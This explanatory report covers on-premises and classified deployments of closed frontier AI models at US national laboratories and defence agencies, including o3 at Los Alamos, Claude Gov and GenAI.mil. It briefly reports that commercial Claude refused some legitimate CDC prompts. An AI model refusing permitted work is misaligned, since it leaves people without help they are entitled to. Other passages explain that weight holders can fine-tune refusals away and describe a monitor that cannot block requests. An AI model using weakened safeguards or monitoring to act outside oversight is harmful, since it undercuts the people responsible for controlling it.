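# On-Premises Deployment of Closed Frontier AI Models at National Laboratories and Government Agencies

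## Closed models, weights and the places they can run

On-premises deployment of a closed frontier AI model means running one of the most capable models of its time inside the customer's own facility, even though the developer does not publish the model. This is unusual because companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google normally keep their best models on servers that they or their cloud partners control, and customers send text over a network and get text back. Parts of the US government have recently obtained more than this. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (January 2025) that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. In May 2026 the War Department, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, announced agreements with eight companies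 to deploy their AI on its classified networks.

The two announcements sound alike but may describe quite different things, depending on where the model's weights are and who can access them.

### What weights are, and why a copy is for good

A trained model is mostly a very large file of numbers called weights. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, explains that a model uses its weights to turn an input, such as a user's question, into an output, and that training on many examples sets the weights' values. People who use a closed model have no access to this file. They reach the model through a web page or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another.

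Anyone who has the weights file can run the model, and running it costs very little compared with training it. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that interviewed 32 experts for a study of how to protect weights, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense but still needs computing power, which RAND priced at under half a cent for about 750 words of text. He also needs the model's architecture, the structure that exists before training begins, which he might be able to work out from the weights. These figures are for older models, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026) put the cost of training a frontier model in the hundreds of millions of dollars, so the gap between training and running costs remains large.

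RAND calls the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI company. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they run, argues that for many providers the trained model is the entire product, and a competitor with a copy could sell the same service at negligible extra cost. The weights are the most valuable part to protect and, in RAND's judgment, also one of the easier parts to defend, which is a practical reason to guard them first. They run to terabytes, which makes a transfer easier to notice, and few people ever need to read the whole file. The architecture is harder to keep secret because an engineer can remember it and many colleagues need to know it, and much of the training data comes from public sources.

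A developer cannot recall a model's weights once others have copied them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the public release of weights as irreversible because people who have downloaded the file can keep it and pass it on, even if the developer takes it off a website. RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model of its day leaked irreversibly, based on press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. The developer also loses control over how the copied model behaves. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but someone who holds the weights can train that refusal away, which NTIA describes as far cheaper than building a model from scratch. The host of a closed model can fix a flaw for all users at once, but a developer cannot count on a fix reaching copies that others hold.

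All this evidence concerns weights that were published or stolen. Keeping a single copy in a guarded government building is less risky, because the holder has its own reasons to keep the file safe and could delete it if the developer asked. But the developer would have to trust that the holder had deleted it, and if the building's security failed, the loss would be as permanent as any other.

NTIA points out that people who run a model on their own machines need not share their data with the developer, and gives health care and finance as fields where this matters. It matters at least as much to a government agency whose questions to the model are state secrets. NTIA also notes that this privacy makes it hard for the developer to monitor misuse.

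An agency could avoid the negotiation by downloading an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published. OpenAI itself released two in August 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent tests. An agency that buys a closed model therefore gets a lead of some months, and perhaps support from the people who built it. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, described its May 2026 agreements as covering both open-source and proprietary providers, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

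### Clearances, air gaps and Impact Levels

The US government has three main classification levels for sensitive information: confidential, secret and top secret (Martin, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, 2026). To see this information, a person needs a personnel clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation and which allows access up to a given level. A company or institution needs a facility clearance from the government to hold or access classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency handles facility clearances for defence contractors.

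Classified computers are usually air-gapped, which means that no network connection links them to the public internet. They may still belong to a large network of their own. SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for secret communications, connects military organisations with one another and with some other federal agencies. An air gap also doesn't prevent a vendor's employee with a clearance from working on site. But anything new, including a better version of a model, has to be brought in without using the internet, for instance on a disk.

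For cloud computing the Defense Department has a scale of its own, the Impact Level, which grades how sensitive the data in a given cloud may be. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) maintains the rules, and DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) has four levels, with gaps in the numbering:

- Level 2 is for public data and unclassified data of low sensitivity. Military users reach it over the internet and may share the cloud with the general public.
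- Level 4 is for "controlled unclassified information", data that is not secret but that a law or policy tells agencies to protect.
- Level 5 is for controlled data that needs more protection than that, and for unclassified national security systems.
- Level 6 is for classified data up to secret.

The largest step is from Level 5 to Level 6. At Level 6 the provider must dedicate the entire infrastructure to government use and keep it separate from everything else it runs, and users connect through SIPRNet or another approved private circuit. DISA expects the result to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial cloud, but only a provider under contract to a federal department may offer one, so a company cannot build it before finding a customer. A part of the Defense Department must sponsor the provider for authorisation. An accredited outside assessor then checks the security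 controls, DISA decides whether to grant a provisional authorisation, and each agency that wants to use the cloud separately decides whether to accept the risk to its own data. Level 6 adds facility and personnel clearances to these requirements.

DISA's guide stops at secret. "Impact Level 7", which turns up in announcements about AI, is by Breaking Defense's account a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. (Martin describes Levels 6 and 7 as both going up to secret, which does not fit that account.)

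### Who owns a national laboratory

The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories. The government runs one itself, and the other 16 are government-owned and contractor-operated. This arrangement dates to the Manhattan Project, when the government asked the University of California to operate what is now Los Alamos. The government owned the site, buildings and equipment, and the university supplied the managers and staff.

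A management and operating contractor is an outside body that runs a laboratory under this kind of contract. Jefferson Lab, itself one of the sixteen, notes that contractors can be single universities, groups of universities, private companies or nonprofits, and that the researchers are not federal employees. Stanford University, for example, runs the SLAC accelerator laboratory in California. According to the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*, the government sets the research objectives and keeps the controls it needs over security, safety and spending, while the contractor handles daily operations. The contracts are long and the relationship is close, but if a developer's weights are stored on a laboratory computer, the contractor's employees administer that government-owned machine.

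### Four arrangements

The weights move least when an agency buys the developer's commercial service, because the model stays in place and the government sends its unclassified data to it. The government adds a security check through FedRAMP, a federal programme that assesses cloud products against standard requirements so that each agency does not have to repeat the whole assessment. Kelley reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026) that agencies got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models this way, through a FedRAMP-authorised ChatGPT Enterprise.

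In a classified cloud, the weights sit in separate data centres that a provider such as Microsoft or Amazon runs for government customers. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has a Secret Region approved at Level 6 and other regions for less sensitive work. The developer has to let a copy of the weights leave its usual servers, though the copy may go to a company that already hosts the developer's commercial models.

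A vendor-controlled system runs on hardware in the customer's building, but the vendor keeps administrative control. DISA's guide allows a commercial provider to own and operate a cloud on military premises, provided it holds the appropriate clearances if the data is secret. The guide also includes a network layout for secret-level clouds on military premises whose managers may work on site or elsewhere. Whether a determined customer could still extract the weights depends on protections such as confidential computing, a set of processor features that keep data encrypted in memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it.

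The weights are furthest from the developer's control when they are on a machine the government owns, as with OpenAI's o3 model at Los Alamos. Anyone with full administrator rights on a computer can ordinarily copy its files, and here the administrators answer to the customer. DISA's category of government-owned systems also includes the "tactical edge", meaning computers in the field with military units.

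| Arrangement | Who owns the hardware | Who can copy the weights | Who can see the prompts | Who can update the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised commercial service | Developer or its cloud partner | Developer; possibly the cloud partner | Customer; developer, within the contract's limits | Developer, at any time |
| Classified cloud | Cloud provider | Provider's cleared administrators; developer's cleared staff, if they have access | Customer; cleared provider or developer staff, if the contract allows | Provider and developer, through cleared staff |
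| Vendor-controlled system in the customer's building | Vendor | Vendor's administrators; the customer only by defeating the machine's protections | Customer; vendor's administrators, if the design lets them | Vendor, on site or over an approved link |
| Weights on a government-owned machine | Government | The machine's administrators: agency staff or the operating contractor | Customer and its administrators; developer only by invitation | The machine's administrators, once the developer supplies a new version |

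Only the hardware column follows directly from the definitions. The other entries are inferences from who administers the machines, because developers and agencies publish little on these points. A contract can narrow any of these entries. For example, a cloud provider might promise that its staff will not read prompts, or a laboratory might promise to make no further copies. Such a promise gives the other party a claim if it is broken, but does not make a breach impossible.

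### "Deployed on a classified network"

An Impact Level grades the data that a system may handle. It doesn't indicate who holds the weights, and neither does the phrase "deployed on a classified network", which fits every row of the table except the top one. For example, the War Department's announcement of May 2026 commits SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to "provide resources to deploy their capabilities" at Levels 6 and 7, but it doesn't mention weights. Several of those companies are better known for chips or data centres than for their own models. According to Breaking Defense, some of the companies were still settling the details of their contracts on the day of the announcement.

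OpenAI had been more forthcoming about its own deal two months earlier. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it described a classified deployment that is "cloud-only", with no models on edge devices. OpenAI runs the "safety stack", the layer of safeguards around the model. This includes running and updating classifiers, programs that help it check whether uses stay within the agreed limits. OpenAI engineers with clearances work alongside the government's users. The company did not state outright who can copy the weights. But OpenAI's safeguards would be of little use if the department could run the weights without them on another machine, so the most natural reading is that the government uses the model in a classified cloud and has no copy of its own.

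## OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos National Laboratory

The copy of OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos is the clearest public example of closed weights on a government-owned machine. o3 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. The laboratory designed the first atomic bombs and still works mainly on nuclear weapons, for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a part of the Department of Energy. The laboratory's management and operating contractor is Triad National Security.

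### From testing models to hosting one

OpenAI and the laboratory first worked together on a study of biological risk. In July 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced that the study would measure how much GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, helps people with biological laboratory work. The concern was that such a model could make it easier for a non-expert to create a biological threat. The researchers had earlier found that GPT-4 gave "mild uplift", or a little help, with information relevant to creating such a threat, but those tests used written tasks and a text-only model. In the new study, experts would carry out and troubleshoot a harmless standard procedure in a laboratory, and the researchers would measure how much more of it they completed, and how accurately, with GPT-4o's help. The two organisations later assessed the reasoning abilities of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning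 model.

None of this required OpenAI to hand over any weights, and nobody seems to have planned on it at the time. In July 2024, Nextgov/FCW's *Los Alamos charts a new path on AI research with Venado launch* reported that OpenAI's software would not run on Venado, the laboratory's new supercomputer. Jim Lujan, who managed the supercomputing programme, expected to "cleave off a portion" of Venado for classified work at some point, but the laboratory had no timeline for this. He thought OpenAI's models might have a role on other classified machines.

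The same article helps explain why the laboratory might want a model of its own. Energy Department guidance told staff to keep nonpublic information out of their prompts to commercial AI systems, so a weapons scientist could not paste a classified problem into ChatGPT. The laboratory was working on its own language models for these scientists, including one chatbot to search a document repository and another to help teach newcomers. A commercial model on a classified machine could do both jobs, and the laboratory wouldn't have to train it from scratch.

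### The agreement of January 2025

Six months later, on 30 January 2025, OpenAI announced a changed plan. It would deploy "o1 or another o-series model" on Venado for researchers at Los Alamos and at NNSA's two other main nuclear laboratories, Lawrence Livermore in California and Sandia in New Mexico. OpenAI made the announcement at a meeting in Washington attended by members of Congress and representatives of the Trump administration, which was then ten days old. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* described the deal as part of OpenAI's effort to work with the administration.

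Microsoft's role is unclear. OpenAI said that it would "work with Microsoft" on the deployment and called Microsoft its preferred partner for computing infrastructure, but did not explain what Microsoft would do. Venado is not a Microsoft machine, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) did not mention the company in its own announcement of the deal. One guess is that Microsoft helped to get a model running on unfamiliar hardware, since it hosted OpenAI's models commercially.

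The two announcements also differed in emphasis. OpenAI listed basic science, disease and the power grid before nuclear security, for which it promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on safety from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. The laboratory said more directly that it would install the model to conduct national security research and move Venado to a classified network.

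### The delivery

According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, OpenAI representatives arrived at Los Alamos in May 2025 with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3. The journalist Joshua Keating wrote the article after visiting the laboratory in January 2026, and it was published that April. He doesn't name his source for the delivery, and the official announcements omit it. But the account is plausible, because carrying the file by hand avoids exposing it on any network, and the file is small enough to carry.

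How small depends on the number of parameters, which is another word for the learned numbers that make up the weights. OpenAI has not disclosed this number for o3. Suppose that it is one trillion, and that each parameter takes up one byte:

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 1 byte = 1 terabyte (TB)

An ordinary portable drive can hold that much, so the briefcases were there for security and not because of the file's bulk.

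### Whether the hardware was an obstacle

The model runs on Venado, a supercomputer built by Hewlett Packard Enterprise that opened in April 2024. Venado has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper superchips, each of which joins an ordinary processor to a GPU, the type of processor that does most of the arithmetic in AI. It also has 920 Nvidia Grace CPU superchips, which contain only ordinary processors. Vox reports that the machine performs about 10 quintillion calculations per second, presumably at the low numerical precision that AI models can tolerate. Venado was the world's 19th-fastest supercomputer in August 2025 and the 22nd-fastest by the time of Keating's article.

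For a model to answer quickly, its weights have to be in the chips' fast memory. The laboratory's announcements don't give the amount of memory per chip. If it is 96 gigabytes (GB), the one-terabyte model needs:

1,000 GB ÷ 96 GB per chip ≈ 10.4, so 11 chips

Eleven chips are about 0.4% of Venado's Grace Hopper chips. The assumptions could be well off without changing the conclusion. With half as much memory per chip, the model would need 21 chips. A model of ten trillion parameters at two bytes each would take 20 TB and need 209 chips of 96 GB, still about 8% of the machine.

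These figures cover only the weights. A running model also needs memory for the conversations it is handling. The laboratory would have to run several copies at once to serve thousands of scientists, but Venado has room for more than 200 copies of the weights in the first example. The announcements don't include the number of chips that serve o3, which has to share the machine with the laboratory's simulations.

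Los Alamos had the hardware to run a closed model, and hardware would not be much of an obstacle at the many universities that own a few dozen comparable chips. But the laboratory lacked the model. Aric Hagberg, who leads its computational sciences division, told Keating that for the first time on a really big scale "we find ourselves not in a leadership role". Los Alamos had been at the front of computing since the 1940s, but private companies had built the best AI models, and the laboratory could get a closed one only if a company agreed to supply it.

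### The move to a classified network

According to Vox, scientists at first used the system for a wide range of research, and in August 2025 the laboratory moved Venado to a secure network so that they could also use it for weapons work. But the laboratory's own article, *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (1 May 2025), describes the machine as already moving to a classified network. Mark Chadwick, the associate director in charge of simulation and computation, said in the article that the move had "happened quickly because of the incredible pace of innovation in AI".

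On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3 "after moving to a classified network earlier this year". NNSA (2025) published nearly the same text that day, but referred to OpenAI's "latest o-series reasoning models" where the laboratory named o3. The laboratory's June newsletter item, *Laboratory partners with OpenAI to advance national security* (2025), repeats the text of the January announcement.

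The disagreement leaves open whether o3 ever did unclassified work on Venado. If the machine was already moving to the classified network on 1 May and the weights arrived later that month, the unclassified phase was short, if it happened at all. Keating's description of early, open use might apply to Venado as a whole, which had by then spent a year on unclassified science. The accounts would also fit together if the move began in the spring and finished in August, with scientists using o3 on unclassified problems in between. The public record doesn't show which explanation is correct.

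The laboratory moved all of Venado. Officials described this as the plan all along, which is only partly true, since Lujan had spoken in 2024 of moving a portion of the machine. The move cut off a number of ongoing open research projects, according to Keating, who doesn't name them.

The laboratory's report of 1 May describes the kind of work that was at stake. A team under the physicist Danny Perez used Venado to train machine-learning models that predict the forces between atoms in a material, such as the wall of a fusion reactor. Venado ran tens of thousands of quantum calculations a day, and the team could produce a new model within 24 hours instead of weeks. Perez was working with a research centre in Germany, and foreign partners are difficult to accommodate on a classified American network. Another team was building a model to predict how and when materials fracture, which the laboratory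 hoped to extend to many other materials. The laboratory has not said that either project was among those it cut off.

### What the scientists do with it

Staff use o3 from their desktop computers, typing to it much as the public does with ChatGPT. This account is second-hand because officials would not let Keating question the model himself. Venado is not connected to the wider internet, so users at Livermore and Sandia presumably reach it through a classified network that links the laboratories.

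Keating wrote that the chatbot now has access to some of the country's most sensitive data on nuclear weapons, but it is less clear what o3 can read in practice. During his visit he also saw a robotic library of magnetic tapes, which hold nuclear data so sensitive that the laboratory keeps them off any accessible network. A model on a classified machine can work with the secret documents that its users are allowed to give it, which is much more than a commercial service could access, but it doesn't have unrestricted access to the archive.

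In August 2025 the laboratory listed plutonium ageing and guardrails against biological threats among the planned uses of Venado. Plutonium ageing matters because the United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, so its scientists have to judge from calculations and old data whether warheads stored for decades would still work. Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, also told Keating that AI might help design a high explosive that doesn't go off when dropped, or parts that are cheaper to make.

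It is hard to tell how much of this is o3's work, because Venado also runs conventional simulations and specialised models, and the accounts often don't separate them. When Gary Grider, the director of high-performance computing, talked about giving a simulated weapon a "disease" and then blowing it up a thousand different ways, he was describing physics simulation. A language model doesn't replace that. It could suggest which cases to run, summarise the results or write the simulation code, and Grider said he hoped his people could "get out of the code business".

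The evidence that o3 is useful consists of what people at the laboratory and OpenAI have said about it. Grider told Keating that demand was overwhelming from the start and that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it". This is meaningful, because scientists with other tools at hand don't usually queue for a useless one. But demand is not a measure of results. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said at the August announcement that AI could turn years of scientific work into months, which was a hope and not a finding. None of the announcements includes a test that compares work done with o3 and without it. (Vox's parent company has a partnership agreement with OpenAI, which the article discloses.)

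Popularity might even be a warning sign in this setting. In Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*, Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford University, says that many people treat AI as an oracle that can tell them the truth, "and it can't". He was referring mainly to judgments about actual or possible attacks, but a confident mistake about an ageing warhead would also have serious consequences.

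### Later developments

It is unclear whether Los Alamos has replaced o3. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) referred to unnamed "advanced reasoning models" on Venado. Keating, who visited a month later, mentions o3 but no successor. If the laboratory still uses o3, its scientists have a model well behind those available to civilian agencies, which by 2026 could get GPT-5.6 models through OpenAI's commercial service.

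OpenAI published that statement to mark a memorandum of understanding it had signed with the Energy Department in connection with the Genesis Mission. President Trump had launched this programme by executive order the month before, putting the department in charge of building an AI platform for scientific research with universities and companies. The memorandum provides for sharing information and leaves specific projects to later agreements, so it doesn't by itself put another model on a laboratory's machine. OpenAI also recalled an event at which more than 1,000 scientists from nine laboratories tried its models on problems from their own fields and gave structured feedback. Working with the laboratories gives a developer this kind of feedback, though it is presumably harder to collect when the problems are secret.

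The department has set 26 challenges for the Genesis Mission, and Scientific American counted seven on nuclear weapons and national security. One is to search the department's archive of old data, which includes results from classified weapons tests and some unclassified material that exists only as handwritten notes or film. Another is to build an automated system that would schedule weapons-related experiments and help steer them while they run. Work like this needs models that can operate on classified data, either in a classified cloud or on a laboratory's own machine.

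Los Alamos and Sandia are to lead 13 projects in the Genesis Mission, on subjects such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. Vox called the programme a $320 million initiative in April 2026, while Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, put it at $5 billion in July. The two figures may cover different periods or budgets.

Two new supercomputers at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, one for weapons research and the other for less sensitive work, should eventually make up for the loss of Venado to open science. Keating reported that the projects cut off from Venado were a big reason for building them. He expected both machines in the summer of 2026, but by July that was out of date. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026), only a first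 server for testing would arrive that summer. Starlight, the first part of Mission, was due later in the year, and NNSA (2026) expected full deployment of the two machines in 2027 and 2028. Scientists who lost their place on Venado in 2025 may therefore wait two years or more for its replacement, unless they find time on another machine.

The laboratory expects each GPU in the new computers to deliver over 12 times the AI performance of one of Venado's. Neither the laboratory nor NNSA said in July whether the new computers would run models from OpenAI or any other company.

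NNSA may also come to rely less on having model weights delivered to a laboratory. In June 2026 it announced a cloud environment for secret and restricted data, set up with Amazon Web Services (NNSA, 2026). "Restricted data" is the legal category for information about the design of nuclear weapons. Such a cloud could in principle give all three laboratories access to a closed model while the weights stayed with the cloud provider.

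### Terms missing from the announcements

OpenAI, the laboratory and NNSA have all described the arrangement publicly, but their announcements include few legal or security details. They give no price or end date. They also don't specify what kind of licence the government holds, who is liable if the weights leak, whether OpenAI can require the laboratory to delete its copy, or whether the laboratory has a right to newer models.

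The announcements also don't state whether the weights are encrypted on Venado or how many of the laboratory's staff can read them. Nor do they state whether the laboratory may train o3 further on its own data or remove some of its refusals. Refusals matter at a weapons laboratory because a model that refuses questions about explosives or plutonium would be of limited use there.

The only control over the model's use that OpenAI has mentioned is its review of use cases, which it described in one sentence in January 2025, before the delivery. OpenAI didn't say whether its researchers can veto a use or only advise against it, or whether they see the prompts. Since Venado joined the classified network, the researchers can learn only what the laboratory is willing to show them.

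## Government-only models and classified clouds

Unlike Los Alamos, most agencies that use a closed model never receive its weights, which stay in a cloud company's data centre. The government usually gets a more isolated network than the public does, and sometimes a different model.

### Microsoft's isolated GPT-4

In an early example, Microsoft built a service for US intelligence agencies that ran a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 on a cloud with no connection to the internet (Manson, 2024, *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*). William Chappell, Microsoft's chief technology officer for strategic missions, said no major language model had run in full isolation before. The CIA had launched a tool similar to ChatGPT the previous year, but only for unclassified work.

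The project took 18 months, and Chappell said his team had not been sure how to do it when they started in 2022. Microsoft overhauled an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa and moved supporting software into the isolated cloud along with the model, because programs there can't use outside services. Only the government could reach the resulting network, which had room in theory for about 10,000 users. It went live on 2 May 2024, but the intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit it, so analysts presumably could not enter classified information on the first day.

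Chappell described the model as "static", meaning that it could read files but not learn from them. A model's weights change only during training, not when it answers questions. But a provider can save its customers' conversations and train a later model on them, and Microsoft was ruling this out. The promise matters even inside a sealed cloud, because a model trained on one agency's questions might reveal them to a user at another.

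This is the classified-cloud arrangement, with a host that OpenAI already relied on for its commercial models.

### Claude Gov and its route through contractors

Anthropic's models reached classified systems through other companies. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in its lawsuit against the War Department and other agencies, it has worked with national security contractors since 2024. One of them is Palantir, a data-analysis company. In November 2024, the two companies announced that they would bring Claude to intelligence and defence agencies through Amazon's cloud. Probably, Anthropic supplies the model, Amazon runs it, and Palantir builds the software that analysts see. Breaking Defense describes Claude as part of Palantir's Maven toolkit, which the military uses on classified networks.

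Claude Gov is a set of models that Anthropic made for national security customers. The War Department began using it through partner platforms in March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out facts neither side disputes. Anthropic announced the models that June. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cites a person familiar with the models as saying they could run in top-secret environments.

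Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* limited access to people who work in classified environments. The name "Claude Gov" may have taken on a broader meaning soon afterwards, because in August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, announced a deal to deliver Claude Gov to all three branches.

In its March 2026 complaint, Anthropic cited press reports that Claude was the only frontier model on the War Department's classified systems. This is consistent with the Los Alamos case, since the laboratory belongs to the Energy Department. Anthropic started building the infrastructure and partnerships for government work in 2023, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted the company for 18 months before granting it a top-secret facility clearance.

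Claude Gov also fits the classified-cloud arrangement, but Anthropic has much less control over it than one might expect from where the weights are held. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic has no backdoor access to the model once it is in a national security system and cannot directly see how the department uses it. Claude Gov is similar in this respect to the copy of o3 on Venado, but a commercial partner with its own Anthropic contract presumably administers the machine that runs Claude Gov, whereas at Los Alamos the customer does.

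In July 2025, Anthropic said that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory would make Claude available to over 10,000 scientists, researchers and staff, for work on subjects including nuclear deterrence and materials science. Anthropic described this as an expansion of existing access, which sounds like more accounts on a hosted service. If so, Livermore uses Claude as an authorised commercial service and, unlike Los Alamos, which is also a weapons laboratory, did not receive its own copy of a model.

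It is unclear whether Livermore still has Claude. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026, after the company refused to drop two limits on military use. A court ruled in August that the order was unlawful retaliation.

### ChatGPT Gov and what "self-hosting" means

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov on 28 January 2025, two days before it announced the Los Alamos agreement. Agencies would host it themselves, which GovCIO Media's *OpenAI Eyes Fed Efficiency With ChatGPT Gov* described as hosting AI models "on premises". Felipe Millon, who led OpenAI's government sales, told reporters that "we give the customers the container images", which are programs packaged with the other software they need to run. These descriptions make it sound as if OpenAI was giving the model to any agency that bought a licence.

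OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025) suggests a more limited arrangement. An agency installs the product in its own Microsoft Azure cloud, "on top of" Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft offers OpenAI's models. The container therefore most likely holds the chat application, including saved conversations and an administrator console, and sends each prompt to a model that Microsoft runs and whose weights Microsoft keeps. Even the application is not on the agency's premises in the ordinary sense, because the agency's "own" Azure cloud is space it rents in Microsoft's data centres.

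An agency could get security approval faster by running the application in a cloud it had already approved, because it could rely on its earlier checks. Millon expected some customers to have the product working within a month. OpenAI was then still seeking FedRAMP authorisation for ChatGPT Enterprise, which it manages itself, and was considering whether to extend ChatGPT Gov to Azure's classified regions. ChatGPT Gov belongs with the authorised commercial services because it gives the agency control of an application and its data but not of a model.

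### Three models on GenAI.mil

The largest of these deployments, GenAI.mil, handles no classified data. It is the War Department's AI platform, open to a workforce of about three million, and it started on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some staff were unprepared for it, and that people in one army office wondered whether the pop-up advertising the platform came from hackers. The platform had more than 1.3 million users by May 2026 and 1.7 million by the end of August.

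On 31 August 2026 the department added ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government, a version of the model from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. OpenAI had announced its participation almost seven months earlier. All three products are for data up to Impact Level 5, which covers much of the department's work. A person familiar with uses at OpenAI told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the vast majority of military work is unclassified, and much of it is paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting.

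OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) places ChatGPT in "authorized government cloud infrastructure" without naming the provider. OpenAI promised that data from the platform would stay in the government's environment and that it would not use the data to train its "public or commercial models". The literal wording leaves room for OpenAI to train a government-only model on government data, though there is no sign that it has done so.

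These products are closest to the authorised commercial service, except that at least ChatGPT Mil runs in a cloud for government customers. The department has not said who holds the weights of any of the three, but the platform does not require it to have a copy, since its staff only need to send prompts and read answers.

### The agreements for classified networks

OpenAI reached its cloud-only agreement for classified networks on 27 February 2026, but didn't name the cloud. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* cited the *New York Times* in noting that OpenAI's models were not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses. Microsoft would be an obvious alternative, given its earlier work for the intelligence agencies. OpenAI said in March that the Defense Department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use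 its services.

The agreements of 1 May 2026 extended this to eight companies and to Impact Levels 6 and 7. The department first listed seven companies and added Oracle a few hours later. The agreements are best understood as permission to deploy. In its announcement, the department promised "lawful operational use" of the companies' AI but named no models, and Breaking Defense reported that there were no availability dates for the models and no figures for what the department would pay.

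The eight companies can't all be supplying the same thing. Some, such as OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, have closed models to protect. Besides model developers, Emil Michael mentioned infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, which may mainly host other companies' models. Oracle (2026) said it would deploy its "advanced AI capabilities" on classified cloud networks and stressed openness and choice "across the entire technology stack". This could describe a host for several developers' models.

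Michael said the department had signed so many companies because it should not rely on any one partner. He was alluding to Anthropic, which was absent from the list. The War Department also said it wanted to prevent "vendor lock", in which a customer finds it too difficult to leave a supplier. With several models on a classified network, the department can switch to another if a developer won't accept its terms.

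Other companies want to provide the data centres. In July 2026 CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to the largest developers, announced a plan to run its cloud inside SCIFs, the sealed facilities where agencies store and analyse classified intelligence. Constantin (2026) reported in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that Leidos, a government contractor, would handle accreditation and secure design, which a commercial cloud company can't easily do alone. She says clearances are in short supply, not chips. If some of these facilities are in the agencies' own buildings and CoreWeave keeps administrative control, the vendor would control a system on the customer's premises, which doesn't appear to be true of any of the products above.

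### What is different about a government model

Suppose an intelligence analyst gives a commercial model a document marked "secret" and asks for a summary. The model might refuse because it takes the document for a leak. A developer can prevent this in several ways:

- It can train the model further, or fine-tune it, on examples in which handling such documents is the right response. This changes the weights.
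- It can change the settings. For instance, it can rewrite the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, so that they explain who the users are. It can also connect the model to a search engine or a store of documents.
- It can loosen or remove a filter, a separate program that checks prompts or answers and blocks some of them.

The analyst may not be able to tell which of these the developer has done, but the difference matters for security. A filter or an instruction is part of the system around the model, so the host can restore it, whereas a change in the weights is copied with the file. Someone who stole a model trained to refuse less would not have to do that training himself, so a government variant could be more dangerous to lose than the commercial version. Fine-tuning is also more work for the developer, which probably has to repeat it for each new model.

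In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The court's order doesn't quote the prompts, but a disease agency's questions might well resemble requests for help with a biological weapon. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the CDC. The court recorded no complaint from the agency about the solution and didn't specify whether Anthropic had changed the model, its settings or its filters.

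Anthropic has been clearer about Claude Gov. It lists four improvements over its ordinary models:

- fewer refusals when the user is working with classified information;
- a better understanding of documents in intelligence and defence;
- greater proficiency in languages and dialects that matter to national security;
- better interpretation of cybersecurity data.

In its complaint, Anthropic refers to a "custom fine-tuned version of Claude developed for classified networks", so at least one such model has different weights. Training is also the natural way to improve a model's command of a dialect, because changing settings alone would do little.

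Claude Gov's lower refusal rate could come from the model's weights, the safeguards around it, or both. Anthropic's commercial service has safeguards that monitor for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. The court found that Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor can't block requests or affect the model's behaviour, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Anthropic's announcement doesn't separate the effects of the weights and the safeguards or give any refusal rates. Anthropic says the models went through the same safety testing as the rest of the Claude family.

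Anthropic also gave the military a more permissive usage policy, which allows uses such as analyzing foreign intelligence. A usage policy is a contract term and does not change the software, so a model may still refuse a permitted request or carry out a forbidden one.

For the other products, the developers have disclosed less:

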